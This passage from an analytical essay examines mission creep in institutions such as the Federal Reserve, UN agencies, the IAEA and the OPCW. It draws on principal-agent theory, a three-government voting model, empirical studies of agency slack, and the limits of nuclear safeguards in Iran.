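In June 2026 Warsh announced five task forces. The one on the balance sheet, whose leaders include the economists Raghuram Rajan and Jeremy Stein, will examine the costs, benefits and "institutional implications" of the present system (Federal Reserve, 2026). It has not reported as of early December, and Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026) quoted Warsh as expecting recommendations early in 2027. The same article put the Fed's holdings at around $6.8 trillion in late October, slightly more than in July. Shrinking the holdings much further would mean changing how the Fed controls interest rates and letting banks hold less emergency cash, which some people think would make banks riskier. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new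 tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) reports that many economists and Fed officials deny that the holdings distort markets.

So far Warsh has changed the Fed's communications more than its tools. He has cut back on forward guidance, the practice of hinting at future interest rates. But he told the Senate in July that the Fed could still expand its holdings in a crisis (APA, *Fed-Chef Warsh für "schlankere Bilanz" der Notenbank aus*, 2026). So even if he succeeds in shrinking those holdings, the Fed will keep the power that first made them grow.

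### Does independence keep a mandate narrow?

Central banks are independent in the sense that politicians may not dictate interest rates or dismiss officials for setting them too high. This protects a narrow mandate against one danger, that a government will use the bank to finance itself or win an election. Trump had made clear that he expected his nominee, Warsh, to lower rates, but in September 2026 the Fed under Warsh raised them for the first time in three years, because inflation was too high.

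Independence also makes it harder for a central bank's principals to stop growth that the bank has chosen for itself. The Fed's two new tools allow a rough comparison. Emergency lending has needed the Treasury Secretary's consent since 2010, and it ended within months when he withdrew it. Asset purchases need only the Fed's own vote, and its holdings are still more than eight times as large as in 2006. The comparison is not entirely fair, since loans fall due while long-term bonds can last thirty years, and banks never relied on the lending programmes as they rely on reserves. But Powell now thinks the purchases may have gone on too long, and nobody outside the Fed could have ended them without a new law. The ECB's principals are in an even weaker position, because changing its mandate requires an EU treaty amendment that every member state must ratify.

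Warsh argues that a narrow mandate protects independence, which he thinks is "chiefly up to the Fed". Mingardi (2025), in *Central Banks' Dangerous Mission Creep*, likewise argues that each added task makes independence harder to maintain, particularly on subjects like climate change that have no neutral technical answer. Yet Warsh admits that politicians might have overlooked "a fair bit of mission creep" if inflation had stayed low. This implies that the Fed got into trouble mainly for failing at its original job, and that a central bank that kept prices stable could have continued expanding its role.

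Those who want to narrow a central bank's role may also have other reasons. In his newsletter *Chartbook 444*, the economic historian Adam Tooze reads Warsh's programme as part of the American right's campaign against the administrative state. Trump has tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, and ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court let her stay while the case continues. At the October meeting she voted for a higher interest rate than the one Warsh's committee adopted.

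One option is to grant independence for particular tasks instead of to the whole institution. Warsh proposes something like this when he argues that the Fed deserves deference on interest rates but not on bank regulation. Emergency loans already work this way, because the Treasury Secretary, an appointee of the elected government, has to approve them. The approach is harder to apply to bond purchases. They lower the government's borrowing costs, but the Fed also uses them to fight recessions, so a Treasury Secretary with a veto over them would have a say in monetary policy.

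## Who drives the growth: governments or the institution itself

The Federal Reserve decided for itself to buy trillions of dollars of bonds, but Congress made it a bank regulator. Many institutions have grown in both ways, and the right remedy depends on which is more common. Governments can limit growth driven by an institution's officials by supervising them more closely, but if a few powerful governments drive the growth, closer supervision gives those governments more control.

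### Officials who want a larger job

In 1971 the economist William Niskanen made the simplest case that officials drive the growth. As Liu summarises it, bureaucracies seek bigger budgets and more staff because growth makes the organisation safer and improves its employees' careers.

Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, explain how these organisations behave by their culture instead of self-interest. People defer to bureaucracies for their impersonal rules and expert knowledge, and this deference lets officials define the problems they work on. For example, international organisations have helped decide what counts as "development" and who counts as a "refugee". Barnett and Finnemore also report that every detailed field study they could find, from the World Bank to UN peacekeeping, showed officials with their own agendas.

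On this account, an organisation can grow even if nobody in it cares about the budget. In their later book, quoted by Hall (2024) in *Moving beyond Mandates*, they write that conscientious officials with ambitious tasks "need to reach outside the narrow compartments in which we place them". The centrifuge inspectors who began to count rotors fit this description much better than Niskanen's.

Officials can also drive the growth themselves. Annabelle Littoz-Monnet studied how UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and later the WHO moved into bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biology, although no UN agency had a mandate for it. The Graduate Institute's *International Bureaucracy in Bioethics* (2020), an interview about her research, describes their tactics. Officials never announced that they were taking on a new field, and acted as if the work followed naturally from the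 problem being global. They made ethical questions look technical and recruited eminent experts whose standing helped to justify the work. These tactics would make the expansion less visible to governments, which are unlikely to object to something that looks like a technical seminar.

Institutions can also grow by founding new organisations. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) cites Tana Johnson's finding that governments are losing control partly because international officials help design new bodies and insulate them from government interference.

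### Governments that get what they want

The opposing account starts from the fact that governments create and fund these organisations. In *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can revoke. They note that critics make two incompatible complaints. Some describe international organisations as "institutional Frankensteins" that have escaped their makers, while others think powerful Western governments secretly run them. Hawkins and colleagues think that governments control some organisations more tightly than others, much as they do with domestic agencies.

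Mission creep depends on agency slack, the room an agent has to act against its principals' wishes without being corrected. (Hawkins and colleagues call this "autonomy" and use "slack" for the unwanted behaviour itself.) Slack differs from discretion, the choice of methods that a principal grants on purpose. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a lot of discretion, since they chose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little slack, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

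Some scholars go further and treat organisations as instruments of the strongest states. Liu places Randall Stone's 2011 book *Controlling Institutions* in this group. Hall gives the example of the head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. He insisted on inspecting the United States as thoroughly as other countries, and the United States had him removed.

### A model with three governments

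A small model shows how the rules for correcting an institution affect its slack. Suppose three governments share an institution whose scope is a point on a line from 0 (no institution) to 10. A cautious government wants 2, a moderate one wants 5 and an ambitious one wants 9. Each prefers whichever scope is closer to its own ideal. The institution's officials want 10, and they decide what it does from day to day. The governments can then change the scope if enough of them agree.

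Suppose first that all three governments must agree to correct the officials. If the officials go to 10, all three governments prefer 9, so they can pull the officials back to it. At 9 the ambitious government has exactly what it wants and will veto any change. The officials can therefore stay at 9, and the other two governments can complain but can't stop them.

If two votes are enough, the cautious and moderate governments can outvote the ambitious one, so 9 is no longer safe and officials who try for it end up at 5. Only 5 is safe, because the cautious and moderate governments would vote for it over any higher point, and the moderate and ambitious ones would vote for it over any lower point.

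The unanimity rule looks worse if the founding treaty also needed all three signatures. The cautious government would have refused any scope above 4, because 4 is as far from its ideal as having no institution. It can also veto any later amendment that widens the written mandate. But the officials can drift from 4 to 9 without an amendment, and the ambitious government's veto will then keep them there. Rules that make a mandate hard to change also make drift hard to correct. The European Central Bank's members would face this problem if they wanted to narrow its mandate.

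An expiry date limits how far officials can expand the institution if all three governments must agree to renew it. The cautious government's ideal scope is 2, so it will prefer no institution, which is a scope of 0, to one at 9. Officials who want a renewal then have to keep the scope at or below 4, where the institution is no further from that government's ideal than having none. A court that enforced the written mandate at one government's request would have a similar effect.

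The model assumes that officials want 10. Barnett and Finnemore object that principal-agent theories explain nothing until somebody specifies what officials want, which the theories themselves don't do. Hawkins and colleagues agree that the framework implies no particular preferences, but regard this as a strength. This also makes the assumption easy to vary. If the officials wanted 3, they could keep the institution at 3 under unanimity, but under majority rule the moderate and ambitious governments would push it up to 5 against the officials' wishes.

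### A UN agency whose leaders disagreed

Officials do sometimes want less growth. Hall traced how the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which supports projects in poorer countries, came to work on adapting to climate change, although states had founded it in 1965 with no environmental mandate. She conducted more than fifty interviews and read board decisions and speeches by UNDP's heads.

In the 1990s two Administrators built up UNDP's environmental work, mostly with money from the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund that governments had set up for such projects. Mark Malloch-Brown took over in 1999. UNDP was short of money, and he thought it worked on too many subjects that other UN agencies knew better. He downgraded the environment, closed the forestry programme and set out to cut the headquarters policy bureau from 250 staff to fewer than 120. In 2000 the executive board, which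 represents member states, dropped the environment as a core priority.

His successors reversed this. Kemal Derviş did not start out as an advocate of climate work, but by 2007 he was telling the board that it was central to development, and in 2008 the board endorsed adaptation as part of UNDP's job. His successor, Helen Clark, called UNDP the "UN agency with a climate and development mandate". UNDP had no adaptation projects in the early 2000s and 193 by October 2013.

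The board followed the Administrator each time, whether the Administrator wanted to shrink the work or expand it. This is good evidence that officials do not always want more work. It is weaker evidence that governments had no part in the growth, because Hall had no access to records of private meetings between UNDP and its members. Governments also supplied the money. Japan alone gave $92.1 million in 2008 for adaptation in African countries, and Hall doubts that UNDP would have hired so many people without the new climate funds.

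The funds also weakened the board's control. Environmental staff could keep working even under Malloch-Brown because their money came from outside the core budget. When a board votes to end an activity, some of its own members may still be paying for it through another channel.

### What 630,500 job postings show

One agency isn't enough to show which pattern is typical, so Liu's 2026 study covers 234 international organisations. It uses job postings to measure what each organisation does in practice, because treaties change too rarely to show this. UNESCO's formal mandate for education, for example, has not changed, but its hiring has moved away from the subject. Liu collected 630,500 postings from 2007 to 2024, sorted 3,106 of them by hand according to subject, and used these to train a language model that sorted the rest. A posting that covers agriculture, trade and development counts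 as a third of a job for each. Averaging over an organisation's postings gives each subject's share of its new work.

Job postings are probably more honest than annual reports, because organisations write them to attract suitable candidates and governments take little notice of them. But they show only growth in subject matter, not in powers. An agency could gain the power to fine people and still advertise for the same lawyers.

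Liu then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in a group the event should not have affected. If the affected group's share of digital work rises from 5 to 15 percent while the comparison group's rises from 5 to 8, the estimated effect is 7 percentage points. The events were the Paris climate negotiations of 2015 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Liu left out organisations that already specialised in the subject and divided the rest by whether their lead country, the member with the largest economy, had begun to mention it more in its UN speeches. To test whether growth reverses, Liu also compared American-led organisations with others after Donald Trump's election in November 2016.

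| Event | Organisations | Change in share of new work |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Lead country gave AI more priority | Up 23.7 points (AI and telecommunications) |
| ChatGPT's release | Lead country did not | No clear change |
| Paris negotiations | Lead country gave climate more priority | Up 27.5 points (climate) |
| Paris negotiations | Lead country did not | No clear change |
| Trump's election | American-led development bodies | Down 26.1 points (climate) |
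| Trump's election | All American-led bodies | Down 8.6 points (climate), not statistically significant |

The climate increase equals about 121 extra hires at each of 43 organisations. Since staff numbers in the UN system grow by only about 3 percent a year, much of the new work must have replaced old work. A former senior IMF official told Liu that new climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline" for traditional macroeconomists.

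Liu argues that officials take the initiative, using the priorities of their organisation's most powerful member to judge where it will bring results. To test whether governments were simply driving the growth through funding, Liu matched the postings of 90 organisations with records of 342,812 earmarked contributions, which donors give for a stated purpose. More earmarked climate money did not predict more climate hiring one, two or three years later.

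The interviews, with fourteen people who had worked at or with eleven organisations, support the same conclusion. The same IMF official said that its leaders "always need to be relevant". At the International Labour Organization (ILO), a senior leader saw the organisation's future in climate, "not these labor issues", while American officials kept warning it off climate work that had nothing to do with labour. Many members and staff of the Caribbean Development Bank wanted more lending to private firms, but Canada was not interested, and the idea made little progress. The bank's work on gender, which Canada did care about, grew. Officials may overstate their own initiative in interviews, but the American warnings suggest that they sometimes go further than their strongest member wants.

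The direction of these findings is more convincing than their size. The AI result combines AI with telecommunications because there were few AI jobs. AI alone made up under 0.2 percent of the average organisation's hiring, so most of the increase must have come from other digital work. Liu also overrode the speech measure for the United States, China and Indonesia because Liu judged that they mentioned AI without wanting broad multilateral governance of it. The result is largely a comparison between European bodies and the UN system. The European group includes the EU's cybersecurity agency and eu-LISA, which runs Eurodac, and it is odd to treat digital work as new for either. The EU was also writing its AI Act in these years, so its agencies may have been preparing for a law that governments had openly chosen. Liu got the same result after dropping the European Commission, but that comparison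 still included all the agencies.

The climate result relies on a comparison group of just four organisations, including eu-LISA. About 35 of the 43 organisations that expanded also appear on Liu's list of American-led bodies. The study is therefore mainly evidence of how organisations respond to Washington, and weaker evidence of how they respond to powerful members in general.

Another problem is that treating the largest economy as the lead country makes the Asian Development Bank American-led, although Liu elsewhere describes the bank as a channel for Japan's climate policy. Liu did find that organisations expanded further into AI and telecommunications when the lead country's economy was much larger than those of the next few members. But there were too few organisations to compare voting rules, so Liu couldn't test whether unanimity protects drift as it does in the model.

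### Sixteen UN bodies

Heldt and colleagues compared the internal rules of 16 UN bodies, using 23 reports by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an external oversight body. They counted the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganisation, which makes 17 cases. Because agency slack is hard to observe directly, they checked whether governments had reacted by bringing in an outside evaluator, creating a monitoring committee, cutting the budget or cutting staff. Two such reactions were usually enough for them to classify a body as showing slack, and they classified eleven of the 17 cases this way.

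They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies combinations of features that go with an outcome instead of estimating the average effect of each feature. Two combinations accounted for nine of the eleven cases. The first is staffing rules that favour the institution, such as letting its head control hiring and promotion, together with wide access for outside groups. The second is the same kind of staffing rules together with a vague mandate and authority spread across many internal units. Heldt and colleagues think that spreading authority makes it easier for an institution's head to shift blame.

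Their published scores also allow a simpler count of how often slack appeared with and without each feature.

| Feature | Slack where present | Slack where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing rules favour the institution | 10 of 11 | 1 of 6 |
| Wide access for outside groups | 8 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| Authority spread internally | 6 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| Vague mandate | 5 of 8 | 6 of 9 |

Control over staff stands out as a factor. A vague mandate makes no difference by itself, which is surprising given the histories of "threat to the peace" and "macro-critical". The Universal Postal Union had one of the most precise mandates and drew the most reactions from governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization, whose mandate the researchers scored as fairly vague, drew none because member states were closely involved in running it.

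Wording may still matter. The researchers gave the WHO the top score for precision, although its constitution aims at the highest possible level of health for all peoples. They also measured misconduct in general, which includes doing too little, so those misconduct scores are a poor guide to mission creep. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, scored highly for misconduct partly because of mismanagement and "organizational malaise".

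The measure has a more serious problem when governments can't agree on a correction. In the three-government model, officials who sit at 9 under unanimity never suffer a budget cut or an inquiry, so Heldt and colleagues' method would record no slack. They acknowledge that it detects slack only after governments have punished it. It can also record slack when only one government objects. Their example is UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member in 2011, after which the United States stopped paying its contribution. American officials saw an agent defying its principal, but many of UNESCO's other principals, including Russia and African and Arab states, had supported the decision.

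### How far the two accounts merge

Seabrooke and Sending describe international organisations as possible "conditional agents", which can take the initiative only while they "dance to the tune of their most important funder". Liu's evidence fits this well. Officials propose the new work, and which proposals survive depends on a powerful member's priorities. In the model, this means officials move their own ideal towards the ambitious government's without needing instructions, and the two conflict only if officials go further than that government wants.

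UNDP fits Liu's theory less well. It turned to climate adaptation in 2007 and 2008, when the United States was its largest member economy and George W. Bush, who had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions, was president. The theory predicts that UNDP would have stayed out. But Japan and other donors were willing to pay, and an organisation with several rich members may need only one of them to support what its leader wants. It is even harder to explain the move into bioethics by a powerful sponsor. Perhaps officials need one only when the new work is expensive or touches something that a powerful government cares about.

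The two accounts are also closer on mission creep than they seem. Growth that pleases the strongest member is still mission creep if the members entitled to change the mandate never openly decided on it. A small state that joined the ILO for its work on labour has the same complaint whether officials or a large donor steered the organisation towards climate.

That complicates the obvious remedy from the 16-body comparison, which is to give governments more control over staff. Governments can lend their own officials to an organisation or pay for particular posts, but Heldt and colleagues expect staff on loan to put their own governments first. At the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, donors controlled much of the hiring because they paid for even key posts with earmarked money. Yet among the bodies whose staffing rules favoured governments, it was the only one to show slack. Heldt and colleagues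 suggest this was partly because only a few of its member states held that control.

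## Nuclear safeguards: an international inspectorate that stayed comparatively bounded

The Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the real counterpart of the invented inspectorate that counted centrifuges. It checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Like the invented inspectors, it found that a state can keep perfect accounts of the uranium it declares and hide the rest. Its job has grown a great deal as a result, but most of the growth followed open votes or new treaties. After almost seventy years, its inspectors still can't close a plant, fine anyone or enter a country that refuses them.

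### What the inspectors count

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, start with bookkeeping. A state reports how much nuclear material each plant holds, receives and ships. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records and with what they can count, weigh and sample themselves. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors find 548, they have to decide whether the two-kilogram gap is a measurement error or a sign that somebody has diverted material. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has opened or moved a container.

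Whether a gap is large enough to matter depends on the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. Mayhew, in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, gives it as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity* warns against reading it as the minimum a bomb needs, and some physicists think a skilled designer could use much less.

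A significant quantity is a fixed weight, 25 kilograms for uranium-235, which makes it hard to reinterpret. "Threat to the peace" is a looser term, and the Security Council could decide that it covered an epidemic. The fixed weight works less well in very large plants. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by one percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

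Inspectors report to the IAEA's Director General, who reports to a Board of Governors with 35 member countries. The Board can find a state in non-compliance, call on it to fix the problem, cut off the agency's assistance to it and report it to the UN Security Council. It can act without proof that a state has diverted nuclear material if inspectors are unable to verify that no diversion has taken place. The Security Council decides on harsher measures, such as sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

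### From single reactors to whole countries

At first, safeguards covered only the items listed in a particular agreement. A country that sold a reactor usually required them as a condition of sale. According to Mayhew, the Board approved rules for small reactors in 1961, extended them to large ones in 1964, and by 1968 had added plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel.

The largest expansion came with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for these comprehensive agreements. Governments negotiated the model themselves, and each then signed its own agreement. The agreements greatly widened what the IAEA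 safeguarded but kept its means narrow. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" in plants that the state had declared.

The weakness of this arrangement became obvious after the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors working under a Security Council resolution discovered that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement, had been secretly enriching uranium by several methods. By one estimate, it could have had a bomb by the autumn of 1993. In its annual report for 1990, the IAEA had found it "reasonable to conclude" that the material under safeguards remained in peaceful use. That may have been a fair conclusion about the material inspectors knew of, but it gave no warning about the rest.

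North Korea's comprehensive agreement took effect in 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that the country had reprocessed more fuel than it had declared, and American satellite pictures pointed to a hidden waste store. In February 1993 the Board resolved that access to further sites was "essential and urgent". It was invoking the agency's power to carry out special inspections, which INFCIRC/153 allows when routine visits are not enough. The agency had formally used this power only three times before 1992, always at declared sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider. North Korea left for good in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

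IAEA officials had meanwhile begun separating reforms they could adopt under existing agreements from those that needed new authority. The Board let them go ahead with the first group in 1995. The second group became the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state is free to accept or decline. It gives inspectors information about a country's whole nuclear industry and quicker access to more places, including the workshops that make parts for enrichment plants. The IAEA's members extended its authority to these workshops by writing a new agreement, whereas the invented inspectorate had claimed authority over rotors on its own.

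By the IAEA's count, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force in 2024. For 75 of them the agency drew the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, remained in peaceful use. It usually takes four to ten years to reach this conclusion for the first time. Because inspectors have access to more information under the protocol, they can then visit less often, for example inspecting a power reactor once a year instead of four times.

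### Looking for material that nobody declared

The Additional Protocol did not settle what inspectors may do in the 45 countries that have a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol. In 2014, two lawyers gave opposite answers.

Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office for 28 years, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that inspectors may look for undeclared material even in states that have not accepted the Additional Protocol. The model safeguards agreement gives the IAEA "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, and its drafters rejected a proposal to restrict inspections to the material a state reported. Between 1991 and 1993, the agency's Board repeatedly confirmed that inspectors must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. In her view,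 the protocol added better tools for a task the agency already had. She rejects the idea that inspectors may follow up signs of hidden material but not search for them, because inspectors would seldom find such signs without looking.

In Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood*, Dan Joyner calls this revisionist. The clause Rockwood relies on also requires inspectors to act "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and those terms describe only one procedure for undeclared material, the special inspection. Joyner therefore concludes that the agency's authority extends only as far as its tools. He points out that Mohamed ElBaradei, a former Director General, wrote that for decades people expected the agency only to verify what states had declared. Joyner also argues that the Board can't settle the matter, because each safeguards agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and one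 state. The judges in the WHO case similarly held that a properly conducted vote can't enlarge an organisation's powers.

Rockwood has the stronger argument on the text. Joyner describes special inspections as a cooperative process that needs the state's permission, but the official history he quotes gives two routes. The state can agree, or the Board can decide that an inspection is urgent and essential, as it did with North Korea. Joyner also warns that Rockwood's reading would let inspectors go anywhere as often as they liked, but she doesn't claim that. She accepts that inspectors' tools are limited without a protocol. Inspectors can still study satellite pictures and trade records without entering the country.

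Joyner is more convincing about what governments thought they had signed. Iran, whose agreement took effect in 1974, could reasonably have expected auditors, and until the early 1990s it got them. Mayhew, who sides with Rockwood on the law, reports that a former official compared the power to a "sleeping genie" that Iraq woke up.

### The revolt of 2012

Meanwhile, officials were changing how they planned inspections. They had applied much the same checklist to every plant of a given type. In the 1990s they began to assess each country as a whole and to work out the ways it might obtain material for a bomb. They used whatever relevant information they had, including intelligence from other governments. In 2004 they started to call this the State-Level Concept.

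Nobody seriously objected for eight years. In 2012 Russia accused the officials of making decisions about safeguards "behind closed doors", and other states joined in. Mayhew interviewed people who were there and found several causes. A senior official gave a speech in 2010 that made an old practice sound new. In 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance, largely on the basis of American intelligence, and some governments feared that politics would influence the agency's conclusions. Others suspected the agency of trying to apply the protocol's measures indirectly in countries that had never accepted it.

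The officials had described their work in annual reports, but these were long and technical, and a small country's mission in Vienna might have one diplomat covering many subjects, so the principals may not have noticed. It is also unclear what they had approved. In 2002 the Board "took note" of an early version of the new approach. Mayhew writes that in Vienna this usually counts as approval, while Rockwood calls it a neutral acknowledgement.

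An eleven-page explanation in 2013 made matters worse. Officials then held six technical meetings with member states, and the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) promised that the concept would bring no "additional rights or obligations" and no new interpretation of existing ones. Most critics accepted this. The agency kept the concept, and by the end of 2019 officials had written individual plans for 131 states.

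### The IAEA on the four dimensions of scope

The IAEA's safeguards have grown on every dimension, though to very different degrees.

| Dimension | Early 1960s | Now | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Items listed in an agreement | All peaceful nuclear material in most countries, declared or not | Treaty members; the Board, disputed, for undeclared material |
| Means | Accounts and visits to listed plants | Also satellite pictures, trade data and, under the protocol, wider access | States that accepted the protocol; officials for the methods of analysis |
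| Duration | Set by each agreement | Usually as long as the state stays in the NPT | Treaty members, who extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995 |
| Territory | A few plants | 190 states | Each state for itself |

Safeguards still deal with nuclear material, and inspectors still cannot compel states to comply. The Security Council has added some special tasks, such as checking whether Iran has suspended enrichment, but it did so by open resolution. Only the search for undeclared material and the State-Level Concept come close to mission creep. Both are debatable, because member states had asked officials for stronger safeguards and kept praising the work until 2012.

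The need for states' consent did most to keep the inspectorate within bounds. When officials wanted wider access, they had to ask each state separately, and 45 have still not agreed. It also helped that inspectors were measuring material they could count. The bitter disputes began only when their work moved from weighing material to judging whether a country might be hiding some, a question that no numerical threshold like 25 kilograms could settle.

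The Board also paid attention, though late, and officials had to explain themselves for two years. The agency's lack of power to punish probably contributed indirectly to the Board's vigilance. Inspectors can harm a government only by reporting it to others who can act, so governments care very much about how inspectors reach their conclusions.

Tight budgets have constrained the inspectorate less than they appear to. The amount of material under safeguards rose by 14 percent in the five years before the 2014 report, while the budget, in Rockwood's description, was static. That kept the inspectorate from growing much, but it also gave officials a reason to replace routine visits with analysis, and that change set off the revolt. More recently, in a statement to the Board, the EU (2025) noted a "serious liquidity situation" at the agency caused by members' late payments.

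### The price, and Iran since June 2025

An inspectorate that depends on consent can be shut out or can miss things, and Iraq is the best-known case of a miss. But weak powers did not always lead to wrong answers. In early 2003, inspectors who had returned to Iraq reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded despite this finding, which was correct.

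Iran shows what happens when a state shuts inspectors out. On 12 June 2025 the Board found it in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

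The IAEA estimates that, at the time of the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. At 60 percent, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) sets a goal of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within one month. Inspectors have not seen the stockpile since the attacks.

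Inspectors returned to Iran for a while. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the agency's Board passed another resolution against Iran. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged plant except one in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. Inspections stopped when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

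In June, after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (Reuters, 2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. Few followed, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". The IAEA doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the first attack.

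Iran has answered that it can't discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and wanted assurances that nobody would misuse what the agency learns. Iran's position has some force, because an accurate list of what survived the bombing would also show an attacker what to target. But the safeguards agreement has no clause that lets Iran suspend it, and the IAEA insists in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the agreement remains in force.

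A wider mandate would not have helped. Iran had declared most of the bombed plants long before, so the inspectors have a right to see them even on Joyner's narrow reading. They cannot enforce that right, and the governments that could enforce it disagree. On 10 June 2026 the IAEA Board restated its finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, but its resolution still left open when to send the Security Council the formal report that such a finding requires.

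Inspectors who could force their way in might know today where the uranium is. But 182 states would probably not have signed agreements with such inspectors, given how many have declined even the protocol. Much of the agency's reach seems to depend on its inability to force entry.

### The chemical weapons inspectors and the vote of 2018

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which oversees the 1997 ban on such weapons, began with stronger inspection powers. Under its convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Members have been wary of this power, and none had used it by 2018.

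The convention is less clear about what inspectors may say after an attack. During the war in Syria, an OPCW mission established whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. For two years a joint OPCW-UN team named culprits, including the Syrian government, under a Security Council mandate. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the mandate's renewal in 2017.

Britain then took the matter to the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that the convention gave the inspectors no such task, that adding one required an amendment, and that assigning blame was the Security Council's job. Supporters replied that the convention already made the members responsible for ensuring compliance, and that inspectors would deter little if they could confirm sarin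 had been used but not identify who had used it.

The members made the decision openly, by the two-thirds majority the convention requires for matters of substance. If Russia was right that an amendment was needed, they still exceeded their powers, as the WHO's assembly had. No court has ruled on the question. The new task was also limited, because the investigators could name a culprit but not punish one.

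Syria refused to let the investigators in. Working from outside the country, they concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The change also weakened the organisation's practice of settling most questions by consensus. Since 2018, Russia and others have regularly forced votes, including on the budget that pays for the investigators.

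## Which institutional features have kept mandates narrow

The nuclear inspectors had material they could measure, host states that could refuse them, a separate body to punish offenders and a tight budget. Because all of these were present at once, we can't tell from the agency's history which ones kept it within its mandate. Comparing institutions that differ mainly in one feature gives better evidence, though few such comparisons fully isolate that feature.

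### A closed list of tasks

A founding treaty is closed if it states where cooperation will end, for example at free trade in industrial goods. It is open-ended if it sets an aim that can never be fully achieved, such as the "ever closer union" in the EEC's treaty. People who want the institution to take up a new subject can argue that an open-ended aim already covers it, but if the treaty is closed, they have to ask governments for a new one.

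*Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022) followed 41 regional organisations between 1950 and 2019 and counted how many of 25 policy fields each one worked in. Those with closed founding treaties added 3.1 fields on average over their lifetimes, and those with open-ended treaties added 8.1. In year-by-year estimates that allowed for members' wealth, trade and political systems, closed organisations hardly grew with age, while open-ended ones gained a field roughly every seven years.

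NAFTA, an early 1990s agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, had a defined goal of free trade in goods, services and investment, and its institutions went through one minor reform in thirty years. The treaty behind Mercosur, a South American bloc, dates from the same period and repeats the European Economic Community's phrase about ever closer union. Mercosur's members reformed its institutions eight times, adding a permanent tribunal and a parliament.

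Britain and six other governments founded the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) in 1960, two years after the EEC began. Both groups started by removing tariffs on industrial goods traded among their members. EFTA had no common tariff towards the rest of the world, so an importer could have brought goods in through the member with the lowest tariff and moved them on duty-free. Haas's theory of spillover would predict a common tariff, but EFTA's members instead required proof of origin and let only goods made largely within the group move freely. They had removed their industrial tariffs by the end of 1966, three years early. The EEC needed strong institutions to negotiate its common tariff with other countries and to set farm prices every year.

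The comparison is imperfect because the seven founding governments already wanted less integration when they chose EFTA. Most members that later wanted more integration left. Britain and Denmark joined the EEC in 1973, Portugal in 1986, and Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the EU in 1995. Of the four remaining members, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway apply most of the EU's single-market law under a separate agreement. EFTA's short list of tasks may have lasted because governments that wanted more integration could get it through the EEC and later the EU.

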